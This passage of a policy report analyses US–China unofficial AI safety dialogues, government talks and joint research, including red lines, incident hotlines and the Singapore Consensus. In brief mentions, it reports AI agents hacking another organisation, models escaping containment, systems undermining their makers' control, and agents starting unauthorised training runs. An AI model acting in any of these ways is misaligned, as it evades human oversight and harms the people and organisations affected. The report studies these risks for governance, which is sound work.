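- copy or improve themselves without human involvement;
- seek power;
- deceive their creators;
- help someone build weapons of mass destruction;
- help someone carry out cyberattacks.

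Developers have since crossed at least the last of these lines. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (700 of them, according to Lim and Kok) hacked Hugging Face, and no federal law required OpenAI to shut the system down.

On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists also presented their red lines directly to senior Chinese officials and to company heads such as Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI developer 01.AI. The organisers reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but did not name them. The officials had little reason to respond rudely to a statement that asked nothing of them personally.

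At a meeting in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, the scientists called AI safety a "global public good" and asked states to agree in advance on how to respond to an AI emergency. They also wanted developers to show that their models stay within the red lines, and they wanted more research into how countries can check each other's claims.

The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai in July 2025. The Safe AI Forum organised it with Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads. The signatories of its statement, again including Hinton and Yao, warned that some AI systems already showed the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' attempts to control them. They called for developers to give safety assurances before deploying powerful models, for red lines that others can verify, and for research into systems that are safe by design.

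Few of these requests have become law. The United States came closest to the Oxford proposals in June 2026, when an executive order invited developers to submit their most capable models for classified testing up to 30 days before release. But the scheme is voluntary and mostly about cyberattacks, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains. China requires companies to register and test their models, but it began building that system before IDAIS existed. Neither government has shown any sign of requiring companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety.

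### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua CISS is older than IDAIS and mostly about military AI. It began with a session on AI at a peace forum that Tsinghua hosted in July 2019. Brookings then approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, and the two sides held their first round that October. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

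Several participants described the dialogue's aims in a public discussion, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, had worried that the United States and China would each build up military AI without knowing the other's intentions, which could lead to a war neither wanted. He also thought it made sense to start with these two countries because rules on nuclear weapons had usually begun between two powers and then spread.

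In April 2024 Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl published some of the points the two teams had agreed on. Both teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control and should follow the laws of war, which require armed forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians. They also agreed that humans should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

The teams also wrote a glossary, because they had found they couldn't be sure what the other side meant by basic terms. They began with six, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". According to Brookings, they compared the definitions their own governments used for each term instead of agreeing on a shared one. This was probably the better choice, since a compromise definition would have hidden the differences that negotiators need to know about.

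Xiao Qian, who had taken part from the start, said in 2025 that the dialogue had met its original aim of building understanding and trust among the experts, but acknowledged that tension between the two countries had limited its progress. Her first claim is believable and rather modest, because a dozen or so experts can come to trust each other without influencing either government.

### Company talks and public conferences

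In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian AI company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Chinese side included people from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the meetings. One negotiator said that the White House and the British and Chinese governments knew about them.

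These meetings were unusual because they included companies that build frontier models. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to leave out the people who build the most advanced systems, so by their reasoning this made the meetings riskier. It may also have made them more useful, because companies can change how they test a model without waiting for a law. The participants published no joint statement, so outsiders can't tell whether any company changed anything.

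Conferences are easier to observe than dialogues. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke by video at the safety forum of BAAI's conference in June 2023 and called for Chinese researchers to contribute to AI safety. Concordia AI has since held safety forums at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In July 2025 Hinton spoke at that conference on the same day as China's premier, Li Qiang, and a year later Xi talked about loss of control in his own speech there.

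The conference gives people who worry about losing control of AI a large audience, and a Chinese official who wanted to learn about the subject could do so there. But the Chinese government also uses the conference to promote its industry and its plans for global governance. Famous foreign scientists help with both, whether or not anyone acts on their warnings.

### How many dialogues there are

Concordia AI counted eight unofficial dialogues on AI between China and Western countries in the spring of 2024 and twelve by September 2026, according to Kimmel. Each dialogue seems to be a series of meetings rather than a single session, since Brookings and Tsinghua alone had met nine times by February 2024. The count excludes conferences, and in 2024 it included Track 1.5 talks as well as Track II.

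The number of dialogues "on AI" also depends on how broadly the term is defined. In October 2025, American and Chinese former officials, academics and business people met in Beijing for the eighth round of a series on the digital economy. They discussed semiconductors and AI among other subjects, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). That series would count only under a broad definition.

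The rise from eight to twelve suggests that private contact continued while official talks had stopped. It is weak evidence about influence, because one meeting with well-connected participants could matter more than ten others.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The strongest candidate for a case in which dialogues or conferences influenced governments came in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time the two countries' leaders had said so together, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In mid-2026 the Asia Society still called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

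The case that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue influenced the statement would be stronger if its participants had the idea before the governments did and could reach the right officials. It would also be stronger if those officials said the dialogue had influenced them, and if nothing else explained the statement equally well.

The US government had adopted the principle of human control over nuclear weapons before Hass and Kahl published the dialogue's view on it, seven months before the Lima meeting. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to match a commitment that the United States, Britain and France had made.

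Kahl was the Pentagon's head of policy when it published the 2022 review, and he later led the American side of the dialogue. So the dialogue's members may well have taken this idea from the US government, rather than the other way round. The dialogue began in 2019 and its members could have discussed the principle before 2022, but the published accounts do not give a date for their agreement on it.

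Both teams in the dialogue could probably get a hearing from their governments. Kahl had left the Pentagon only in 2023, Hass had worked on China at the White House under Barack Obama, and Fu Ying had been a vice foreign minister. But none of the published accounts describes a briefing or memo that carried the dialogue's wording to the people who prepared the Lima meeting.

Kahl said in January 2025 that the dialogue's participants were "proud" that the two presidents had endorsed the principle. The Brookings article *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says more definitely that five years of the dialogue's discussions laid the groundwork for the decision. But Kahl led the American delegation and Brookings hosted the dialogue, so both have an interest in its success.

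Accounts centred on the government credit officials with the Lima statement. A Carnegie Endowment history of Biden's China policy (2026) describes it as one of the administration's own "guardrails", meaning arrangements to stop competition from turning into war. Its passage on the statement doesn't mention any unofficial dialogue.

Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, describes a long effort to get AI onto the leaders' agenda. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a podcast discussion, he says Beijing at first gave the Americans "the cold shoulder". Chinese officials were unhappy about export controls and didn't want to discuss AI safety while competition was growing. The Americans kept trying, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, raised the subject with China's foreign minister, Wang Yi. Gewirtz doesn't mention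 the unofficial dialogues either.

**Why Beijing agreed.** Gewirtz thinks Chinese officials came to see that other countries expected the two most powerful states to show leadership, and that talking had little downside. He isn't sure whether the Americans "wore them down or won them over". He was speaking about AI safety in general, but his explanation fits the nuclear statement well, since the statement committed China to nothing that anyone could inspect. Another Brookings article, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, points out that the statement wasn't a formal agreement.

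Beijing's reluctance had more fundamental causes than a misunderstanding about AI. The Carnegie history reports that Chinese officials often treated communication channels as rewards for good American behaviour. They also argued that better crisis management would encourage the United States to take more risks near China. A few meetings between experts were unlikely to change these views. The improvement in relations after Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023 may have done more.

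The dialogue could still have helped on the Chinese side. If experts close to the Chinese government were willing to put their names to the principle in April 2024, American officials had reason to think Xi might accept it. Chinese officials could also see that the idea had survived discussion with Americans and wasn't a trick. Both effects are plausible, and a former official could confirm either. Until someone does, the dialogue looks more like a minor help than the origin of the statement.

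### The official talks of May 2024

The official AI talks held in Geneva in 2024 are a useful comparison because they should have been easier for the unofficial dialogues to influence. An article on China-US Focus, a commentary website on relations between the two countries, claimed that the Track II talks had laid "an important foundation" for the official ones. Hass and Kahl had also suggested subjects for the two governments to discuss less than six weeks before the officials met.

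The meeting still went badly. In a conversation Brookings published in 2026, Hass called it "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda. China sent officials from its foreign ministry's North America department, while the United States sent officials from the National Security Council and the State Department. The two sides produced no joint statement or project.

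A well-connected unofficial dialogue ought to be good at making sure both governments come to a meeting with the same agenda. Brookings and Tsinghua had been meeting for more than four years by then. Perhaps nobody in government consulted them, or perhaps the officials already knew what the other side wanted and came to complain about it anyway.

The official channel lapsed when Donald Trump returned to office. The Asia Society says this happened mainly because generalist diplomats and White House officials had run the channel, rather than an agency with technical expertise and authority over frontier models.

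### Why the talks resumed in 2026

Private meetings continued through 2025 with some of the same experts, but the new American administration was not interested. Gewirtz recalls that Vice-President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety. This suggests that private dialogue alone is not enough to bring governments together.

The American attitude changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic began briefing officials on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Gewirtz attributes the change to Mythos. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned the model's sudden jump in ability when he said in May that the two countries would discuss guardrails.

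Matt Sheehan told Gewirtz in May that he thought the Americans were the ones pushing the subject. He had heard conflicting accounts of the Chinese reaction. Some officials saw Mythos as just another cyber problem, while others seemed shaken and wanted to talk.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing that month. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. US statements were vaguer. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails", but that it was hard to agree on them while competing. Scott Kennedy (2026), a China specialist at the think tank CSIS, thought the planned AI safety protocol was basically an extension of what Biden had agreed.

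The alarm grew over the summer. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, said the September summit in Washington took place amid concern about models that had escaped containment and hacked other organisations. On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

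Trump and Xi accepted the idea a few days later. The White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed that China had agreed to both and that the next round of talks would be in November.

Unofficial experts had proposed something very similar. IAPS had published a design for an incident channel, and Xiao had called for one in May, though Sheehan said that month that he had "very low expectations" of a hotline as part of a grand bargain on AI. But hotlines are familiar from the Cold War, so officials could have thought of one without attending a Track II meeting.

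The same is true of the dialogue's agenda. Bessent said in May that he wanted to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing models before release. Siddiqui and colleagues had recommended both subjects for official talks. But they chose them partly because the two governments already cared about them, so the match is not surprising.

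The way the talks began also makes it less likely that the scientists played a large role. The Asia Society reports that the AI dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations, over which Trump had given Treasury Secretary Bessent authority. Most experts in the unofficial dialogues had their contacts in foreign policy, defence or science. The Treasury had little experience of AI. Bessent's staff was small and might have welcomed outside ideas, but there is no public evidence of whose ideas it used.

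Alarm over new models therefore explains the timing of the 2026 talks much better than the dialogues do. The evidence isn't conclusive, since Gewirtz was no longer in government. Beijing may also have wanted the talks mainly to steady its relations with Washington, as Geopolitechs thinks it did in 2024. But a serving American official publicly linked the new models to the talks, and no official has publicly linked IDAIS or the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue to them.

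### What the governments have agreed since September

The two governments have agreed to an incident channel, but neither has explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what kind of notice each side would give. By mid-November neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

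Earlier hotlines give some reason for doubt. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. When a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried the military's crisis line, but the Chinese side did not connect the call. An AI incident would pose another difficulty because a private company would probably notice it first. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that he doubted whether the two governments would use the system effectively.

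Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said on 10 November that the wider US-China talks on AI had included technical-level conversations but that the two sides had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said, more narrowly, that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports both statements. The narrower one might not cover a drone choosing a single target, which the broader one would.

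The Chinese account is different again. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more coordination against AI risks and says that AI must always remain under human control. The article does not mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained by 28 November how such an agreement would work.

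Bessent's version closely resembles what the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed by April 2024 about human oversight of weapons. It also resembles a Pentagon directive from 2012, seven years before the dialogue began, which requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. As with the nuclear statement, the Americans already held the principle, so the dialogue's influence depends on whether private meetings made the Chinese more willing to accept it.

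### Effects, claims and coincidences

The table separates what someone has documented from what participants say about their own work, and from cases where one event merely followed another.

| Finding | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| American and Chinese experts agreed on principles for military AI and wrote a glossary | Documented effect, but on experts rather than governments |
| Scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials in March 2024 | Organisers' account of a meeting, with no documented effect on policy |
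| The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue prepared the way for the Lima statement | Participants' claim |
| Unofficial talks laid a foundation for the official talks of 2024 | Commentator's claim |
| The governments agreed on an incident channel after experts had proposed one | Sequence in time |
| Bessent announced a principle on military AI that the dialogue had supported in 2024 | Sequence in time |
| Chinese policy documents gave more attention to loss of control after IDAIS began | Sequence in time |

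The last row deserves more investigation. Sheehan compared the 2024 and 2025 versions of an AI safety framework by two bodies under China's internet regulator, and found that misuse and loss of control had become more prominent. People involved told him that these subjects were on the agenda but that the government hadn't decided what it thought about them. He attributes the change largely to the technology itself, but also to groups inside China that kept raising the issue. Zhou Bowen, whose laboratory co-hosted IDAIS in 2025, is now working on Chinese standards for AI safety. The meetings might have had more effect on Chinese policy than on diplomacy between the two governments if they helped people like him make their case at home.

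The dialogues may have had effects that the table does not show. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, says such meetings are useful partly because they give governments "total deniability". Officials can pick up an idea without admitting where they found it, and may prefer not to thank a group that includes the other side's experts. He also says officials rarely have time to study a subject in depth and rely on outsiders to do it.

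This explanation is reasonable, but it could be given for a useless dialogue as easily as for a useful one. Organisers could address this by keeping dated notes of which officials they briefed and what they proposed, and releasing them after about ten years.

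## What joint research has produced and what it may give away

Chinese and Western scientists also publish together, which leaves a better record than private meetings. Their papers list who signed them and where they worked, but seldom show who wrote which part. The best-known joint works are reviews of evidence, research agendas and advice to developers, and few of them report experiments.

### The *Science* paper and the International AI Safety Report

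*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) appeared online in October 2023, the month of the first IDAIS meeting, and in *Science* the following May. Four of the 25 researchers who wrote it worked at Chinese institutions: Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang at Tsinghua, and Gao Qiqi at the East China University of Political Science and Law. The paper cited estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications dealt with safety. It called, as the IDAIS signatories did, for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety.

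They also made detailed proposals for regulation. A developer would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that its system will stay within acceptable limits, so regulators would not have to prove the system dangerous. Stricter rules would take effect automatically once AI reached certain capabilities, so people who disagree about how fast AI will advance could accept the same law. Governments would also have to be ready to halt the development of exceptionally capable systems. Professors at Chinese state universities put their names to these proposals, although the paper does not single out any country.

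The International AI Safety Report, a much larger project, reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. Governments asked for it at the Bletchley summit, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 100 experts worked on the first edition, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Some 30 countries and several international bodies could each nominate someone to an advisory panel. China nominated Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the United States nominated a lawyer from its Commerce Department, according to a July 2025 notice on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* panel. Panel members were also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries.

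The second edition came out in February 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated panel members, though their list may be incomplete. The panel gave "technical feedback only" and the writers had full control of the text, so China's nominee could comment on the draft but couldn't veto anything in it. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of more than 30 members of the writing team. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were among the 24 senior advisers who reviewed the text.

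No Chinese company appears among the 18 industry reviewers, which include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This is a gap because the report has a section on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and Chinese companies such as Z.ai release such models.

China's nomination and its scientists' advice do not mean that the Chinese government accepts the findings. The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably made it easier for governments to take part. It gives Chinese and Western officials a common evidence summary that their governments did not write.

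### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025 the government of Singapore hosted more than 100 people from 11 countries to decide which problems in AI safety most needed research. Eight scientists, including Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang, had prepared a draft. The participants commented on it, and the organisers revised it several times to keep the points most participants agreed on. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) covers how to assess risks, how to build trustworthy systems and how to control systems once they are in use.

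Thirteen other contributors came from Chinese institutions, six of them from Tsinghua and the rest from Shanghai AI Lab, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, BAAI and Concordia AI. None came from a large Chinese AI company. Little is publicly known about what each of them did. Xinhua Silk Road, a promotional site of the Chinese state news agency, reports that Lu Chaochao of Shanghai AI Lab joined a panel on the range of AI risks and presented his laboratory's approach to trustworthy AI.

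Chinese participants played a larger part in the second edition, which followed a meeting in May 2026. Five of the 14 steering committee members came from Chinese institutions, up from two of eight on the earlier planning committee. Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI was one of three lead writers, and Concordia helped run the secretariat. Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei each had a contributor, as did Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

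The new edition adds a fourth area of research, on how society can withstand AI failures and misuse that nobody managed to prevent. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including that an agent should have only the access its task requires and that people must be able to interrupt it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) says that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn has "little to no competitive cost", and compares this to Boeing and Airbus sharing information on aviation safety. It cites Bucknall and colleagues in support, though they were more cautious about joint evaluations. The claim is reasonable for a list of research problems but too strong for research on how to get the best performance out of a model.

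Neither edition commits anyone to fund or carry out the research. Their main use so far has been to show that Chinese and Western specialists can agree on a fairly detailed list of research problems, including how to test models that can detect when they are being tested and how to keep people from removing safeguards from open models.

### Joint technical work

One joint paper grew directly out of an IDAIS statement. The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 had said that no AI system should improve itself without human approval, but hadn't explained what would count as approval. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to make this red line more precise in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. Six of the 13 authors worked at Shanghai AI Lab, Fudan, Tsinghua or Concordia AI, and four at the Safe AI Forum. The team held a two-day workshop for 20 people from universities,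 companies, civil society and policymaking, who generally agreed on two thresholds.

A developer crosses the first threshold when AI agents do most of its research and engineering. It has reached that point if giving up the agents would reduce its productivity more than dismissing half of its software engineers and researchers. The developer should then still understand in detail how its systems are trained and tested, even if AI does much of that work. It should also be able to detect agents that misuse its computers, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run.

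AI crosses the second threshold when agents can rapidly improve themselves or other systems to the point where they could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. "Rapidly" means within about a year, with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills, and using less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Before then, developers should be ready to warn their home governments quickly of catastrophic risks and able to stop well-resourced attackers, or the AI itself, from stealing their software.

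The organisers chose the 20 people who made these judgements, and the thresholds bind nobody. But a company can check whether it meets the first threshold much more easily than whether it has obeyed a one-sentence red line. The paper also shows how joint safety work can avoid giving much away. Each developer would send its warnings to its own government, and better protection against theft would make it harder for China to steal American models. A Chinese laboratory probably could not use any of the four recommendations to build a more powerful system.

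Companies have worked together on standards too. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a nongovernmental body set up under a UN framework, released two standards for testing the security of generative AI. Concordia AI reports that people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Baidu, Tencent and Ant Group helped write or review them. Ant Group employees wrote most of one standard. The other includes five tests for "excessive agency", meant to keep AI systems from causing unintended consequences. The list of companies is weak evidence of close cooperation, because reviewing a draft can take only a few hours.

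Ordinary academic collaboration also produces technical work. Concordia mentions an international team, including a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, that studied the risks of using AI agents to do science and suggested safeguards. Such papers are much more common than statements signed by Turing Award winners, but they attract less attention.

### How much joint work there is

The table uses data from the *AI safety* page of the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that has the most complete figures on AI safety research. An article with authors in both countries counts once in each column.

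| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| Growth over the period | 66% | 365% |
| Share of AI safety articles worldwide | 21% | 12% |
| Average citations per article | 48.1 | 35.5 |
| Share of the most-cited articles | 30% | 16% |

Tsinghua produced 145 of the most-cited articles, more than any other organisation. American researchers can therefore learn from Chinese work, and the gap in output is closing.

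These numbers depend heavily on what "AI safety" means. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* says that a machine-learning model selects the articles using a very broad definition that includes security and related concerns. The model sometimes selects the wrong ones, and the data exclude articles published only in Chinese. An earlier release counted about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, of which 30 per cent, or roughly 13,500, had American authors. That is more than the newer total for 2019 to 2024, even though the field was growing quickly. The underlying data or the classification must have changed, so small differences between releases mean little.

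Concordia AI used a much narrower definition, counting only research on large models and on AI models for science. It found nearly 15 Chinese papers a month in the six months to May 2024, up from six a month in the previous seven months. The Observatory's total for China averages 94 a month over six years, so most of what it counts as Chinese safety research is probably not about frontier AI.

Neither source gives the number of safety papers with both Chinese and American authors. The closest evidence comes from Bucknall and colleagues, who found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and kept that position. But American researchers wrote most of their safety papers without a foreign co-author. The analysis leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it misses the period in which IDAIS began.

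The National's *Chart of the week* (2025), which uses the Observatory's data, reports that researchers in the two countries co-wrote more than 46,000 AI papers in a decade. The Observatory puts safety at about 2 per cent of AI research. If the same share applies to joint papers, roughly 900 of them, or 90 a year, concerned safety in the broad sense. The true number may be lower, because Chinese researchers work on safety less often than on other parts of AI. Only a small fraction of these safety papers would concern frontier risks.

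Britain ranks second to the United States in the number of AI papers co-written with Chinese researchers, and the European Union as a whole ranks third, according to MERICS, a German think tank that studies China. These counts cover AI papers in general, not just those on safety.

The trend in joint work looks less healthy than the growing list of statements and meetings suggests. In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), Yaqi Li argues that research cooperation on AI governance "intensified" under the second Trump administration. He cites joint reports by Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford researchers, and a March 2026 workshop where people from the Safe AI Forum and Fudan University compared their countries' rules for frontier AI. But he doesn't count papers, and a few active organisations can produce a lot even while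 other researchers work together less.

Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney says that the share of publications with both Chinese and American authors has been falling in recent years, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). In a study of AI research networks, Zhang, Wang and Wei (2026) also found that geopolitics was disrupting established partnerships. But the joint share can fall even if the number of joint papers holds steady, because Chinese output is growing fast. Authors based in China led 40 per cent of the articles that the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, twice the level of 2020. There seems to be no published count of joint safety papers up to 2026, so it is unclear whether safety research has followed the wider trend.

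### Exchanges of people

There also seem to be no published figures for AI safety visits, internships or fellowships between China and the West. Most known cases are individuals such as Ng, who has an Oxford affiliation. The Future of Life Institute's fellows all study outside China.

The figures for AI as a whole are much better. Evans, Rahwan and colleagues studied more than 350,000 AI scientists and five million papers, and a main finding is the title of their article, *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*. This doesn't prove that collaboration improves the work, since successful scientists may find foreign partners more easily.

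People can also carry knowledge between the two countries within a single company, which rules aimed at university exchanges would not cover. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998. In 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train neural networks with many more layers. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese developer 01.AI. In the other direction, Concordia lists a team at the Chinese company ByteDance among the main Chinese safety research groups but notes that people based in the United States did the relevant work.

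### The study of Zhejiang Lab and SAIRI

The most detailed public criticism of joint AI research appeared on 8 December 2025. Strategy Risks, a business intelligence firm, examined two state-backed Chinese laboratories for the Human Rights Foundation, an American nonprofit. The laboratories were Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI), a different institution from Shanghai AI Lab.

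They published about 11,000 papers between 2020 and August 2025, around 3,000 of them with overseas co-authors. The total comes from NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025), an article from the Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly hostile to the Chinese government. The Human Rights Foundation's announcement omits how Strategy Risks searched for the papers and how many of the 3,000 it considers harmful. Its evidence consists of authors' affiliations, funding acknowledgements and selected examples.

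Both laboratories have close ties to the security state. Since 2020 SAIRI's director has been a senior scientist from CETC, the company that built a policing system used for mass detentions in Xinjiang. Zhejiang Lab has partnerships with six military institutes. The subjects that worried the investigators include:

- tracking several people or objects at once across a video, including work with Carnegie Mellon University that the US Navy helped to fund;
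- recognising people by their gait, which Chinese police can use when a face is hidden;
- infrared detection;
- optical techniques that could help with military reconnaissance or biometric monitoring.

SAIRI's papers acknowledge the US National Science Foundation 13 times, the National Institutes of Health three times and the Office of Naval Research once. Britain's public research funder gave the University of Bath $13 million for a programme that listed Zhejiang Lab as an international partner. The study argues that Chinese laboratories gain knowledge through such projects without receiving a grant, and so avoid the checks that a grant would bring. A separate Human Rights Foundation statement also names the EU's Horizon Europe programme as a funder.

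Some of the examples are much weaker than others. The Foundation describes AlphaTracker, a system SAIRI developed with American universities, as capable of "continuous monitoring of individuals in crowded or obscured settings". NTD explains that it is a tool for studying animal behaviour. The same methods might work on people, which is a reason to investigate further but not evidence that anyone used it for surveillance. The Foundation says the collaborations "risk enabling" abuses. In a press release quoted by Fox News, Strategy Risks says the collaborations "facilitated" abuses, a claim that would require evidence that Chinese police or companies used the results.

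These papers cover AI and related engineering in general, not safety research in particular, and neither laboratory is listed among the contributors to the two Singapore documents. The study therefore can't show how often safety work helps Chinese surveillance or makes Chinese models more capable. Unlike research on tracking people through a crowd, a definition of an AI incident has no obvious use for the police.

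The study still matters for safety researchers because Chinese institutions are closely connected, and avoiding two laboratories doesn't mean avoiding everyone who works with them. Zhejiang University and Alibaba helped to found Zhejiang Lab, and each had a contributor to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Shanghai Jiao Tong University founded SAIRI and also has one of the main safety research groups on Concordia's list. These connections justify checking what a partner's colleagues work on, though they don't make every researcher at these institutions a security risk.

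Strategy Risks also points out that Chinese law obliges organisations to help the security services. That would apply to Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab as much as to SAIRI, so a Western researcher should assume that the Chinese state can obtain whatever a Chinese partner learns. This matters little for research that everyone intends to publish, but it is a serious problem for unpublished results or access to a company's model.

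The study also raises the possibility that collaboration discourages criticism of Chinese abuses of AI. It found that only two of about 30 AI ethics centres had publicly condemned such abuses between 2020 and 2025. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation told Fox News that financial ties often keep people from speaking up. Scientists who depend on Chinese partners for a dialogue might well stay silent for a similar reason. But the announcement doesn't compare centres that have Chinese partners with centres that don't, and many academic centres rarely condemn any government.

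### Whether safety research has leaked capability

No public case seems to show a Chinese developer using knowledge from a safety collaboration to build a more capable model. The Strategy Risks study doesn't report one. According to Fox News, the study raises less concern about covert espionage than about universities treating laboratories linked to Chinese security agencies as ordinary partners.

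The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring. A researcher who picks up a useful trick in conversation leaves no record, and the developer who benefits has no reason to mention where it came from. Intelligence agencies might also know of cases they keep secret. But IDAIS, the Singapore meetings and the joint papers have many critics in Washington, who would have good reason to publicise a clear example.

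Publication limits how much a joint paper can give away, because Chinese researchers could read the same paper if Americans had written it alone. A co-author also sees the work earlier, may see code and data that never become public, and gains practical skill from working with the other team. This extra knowledge could be valuable in a long project to train or modify a large model, but it is worth very little in a paper of definitions and advice like that of Clymer and colleagues.

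The 2026 Singapore meeting deserves more concern than most joint papers because it drew contributors from American and Chinese companies that compete directly. Its companion report used developers' accounts of how they manage the risks of AI agents. The published text is available to everyone, but participants may have said more in conversation than they put in writing. They may also have said nothing of value, since the companies had good reason to brief their staff beforehand.

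Open-weight models reduce the extra risk further. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues estimate that the best ones are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models, depending on the task. If American and Chinese researchers jointly study how to remove dangerous knowledge from an open-weight model, the Chinese side gains no new access, but it would if they used an unreleased American model. So the risk depends more on which model the researchers use than on whether they call the project safety research.

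Chinese developers also have faster ways to catch up than joint research. An article in Lawfare cites a joint American and British evaluation that put them about six months behind the frontier. To preserve the lead, the article recommends tightening chip controls and helping American companies act together against distillation. Foreign co-authors don't explain most of China's progress either. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) found that more than 70 per cent of the AI papers in its sample with a Chinese author had only Chinese authors. That figure understates how much Chinese researchers learned from abroad, since they also learn by reading, which doesn't require a joint project.

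Knowledge about safety may be moving into Chinese companies through the same contacts. Galeev, the Concordia researcher who helped to lead the writing in Singapore, also worked on *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which came out in November. Three of its eight contributors work for Z.ai and the rest for Concordia, so it would not appear in a count of international papers. Yet supporters of contact hope for this kind of result, in which someone who has worked on an international research agenda goes on to help a Chinese developer with its risk management. Whether Z.ai changes how it tests and releases models will matter more than the document. Western developers can also use whatever they find helpful in the framework.

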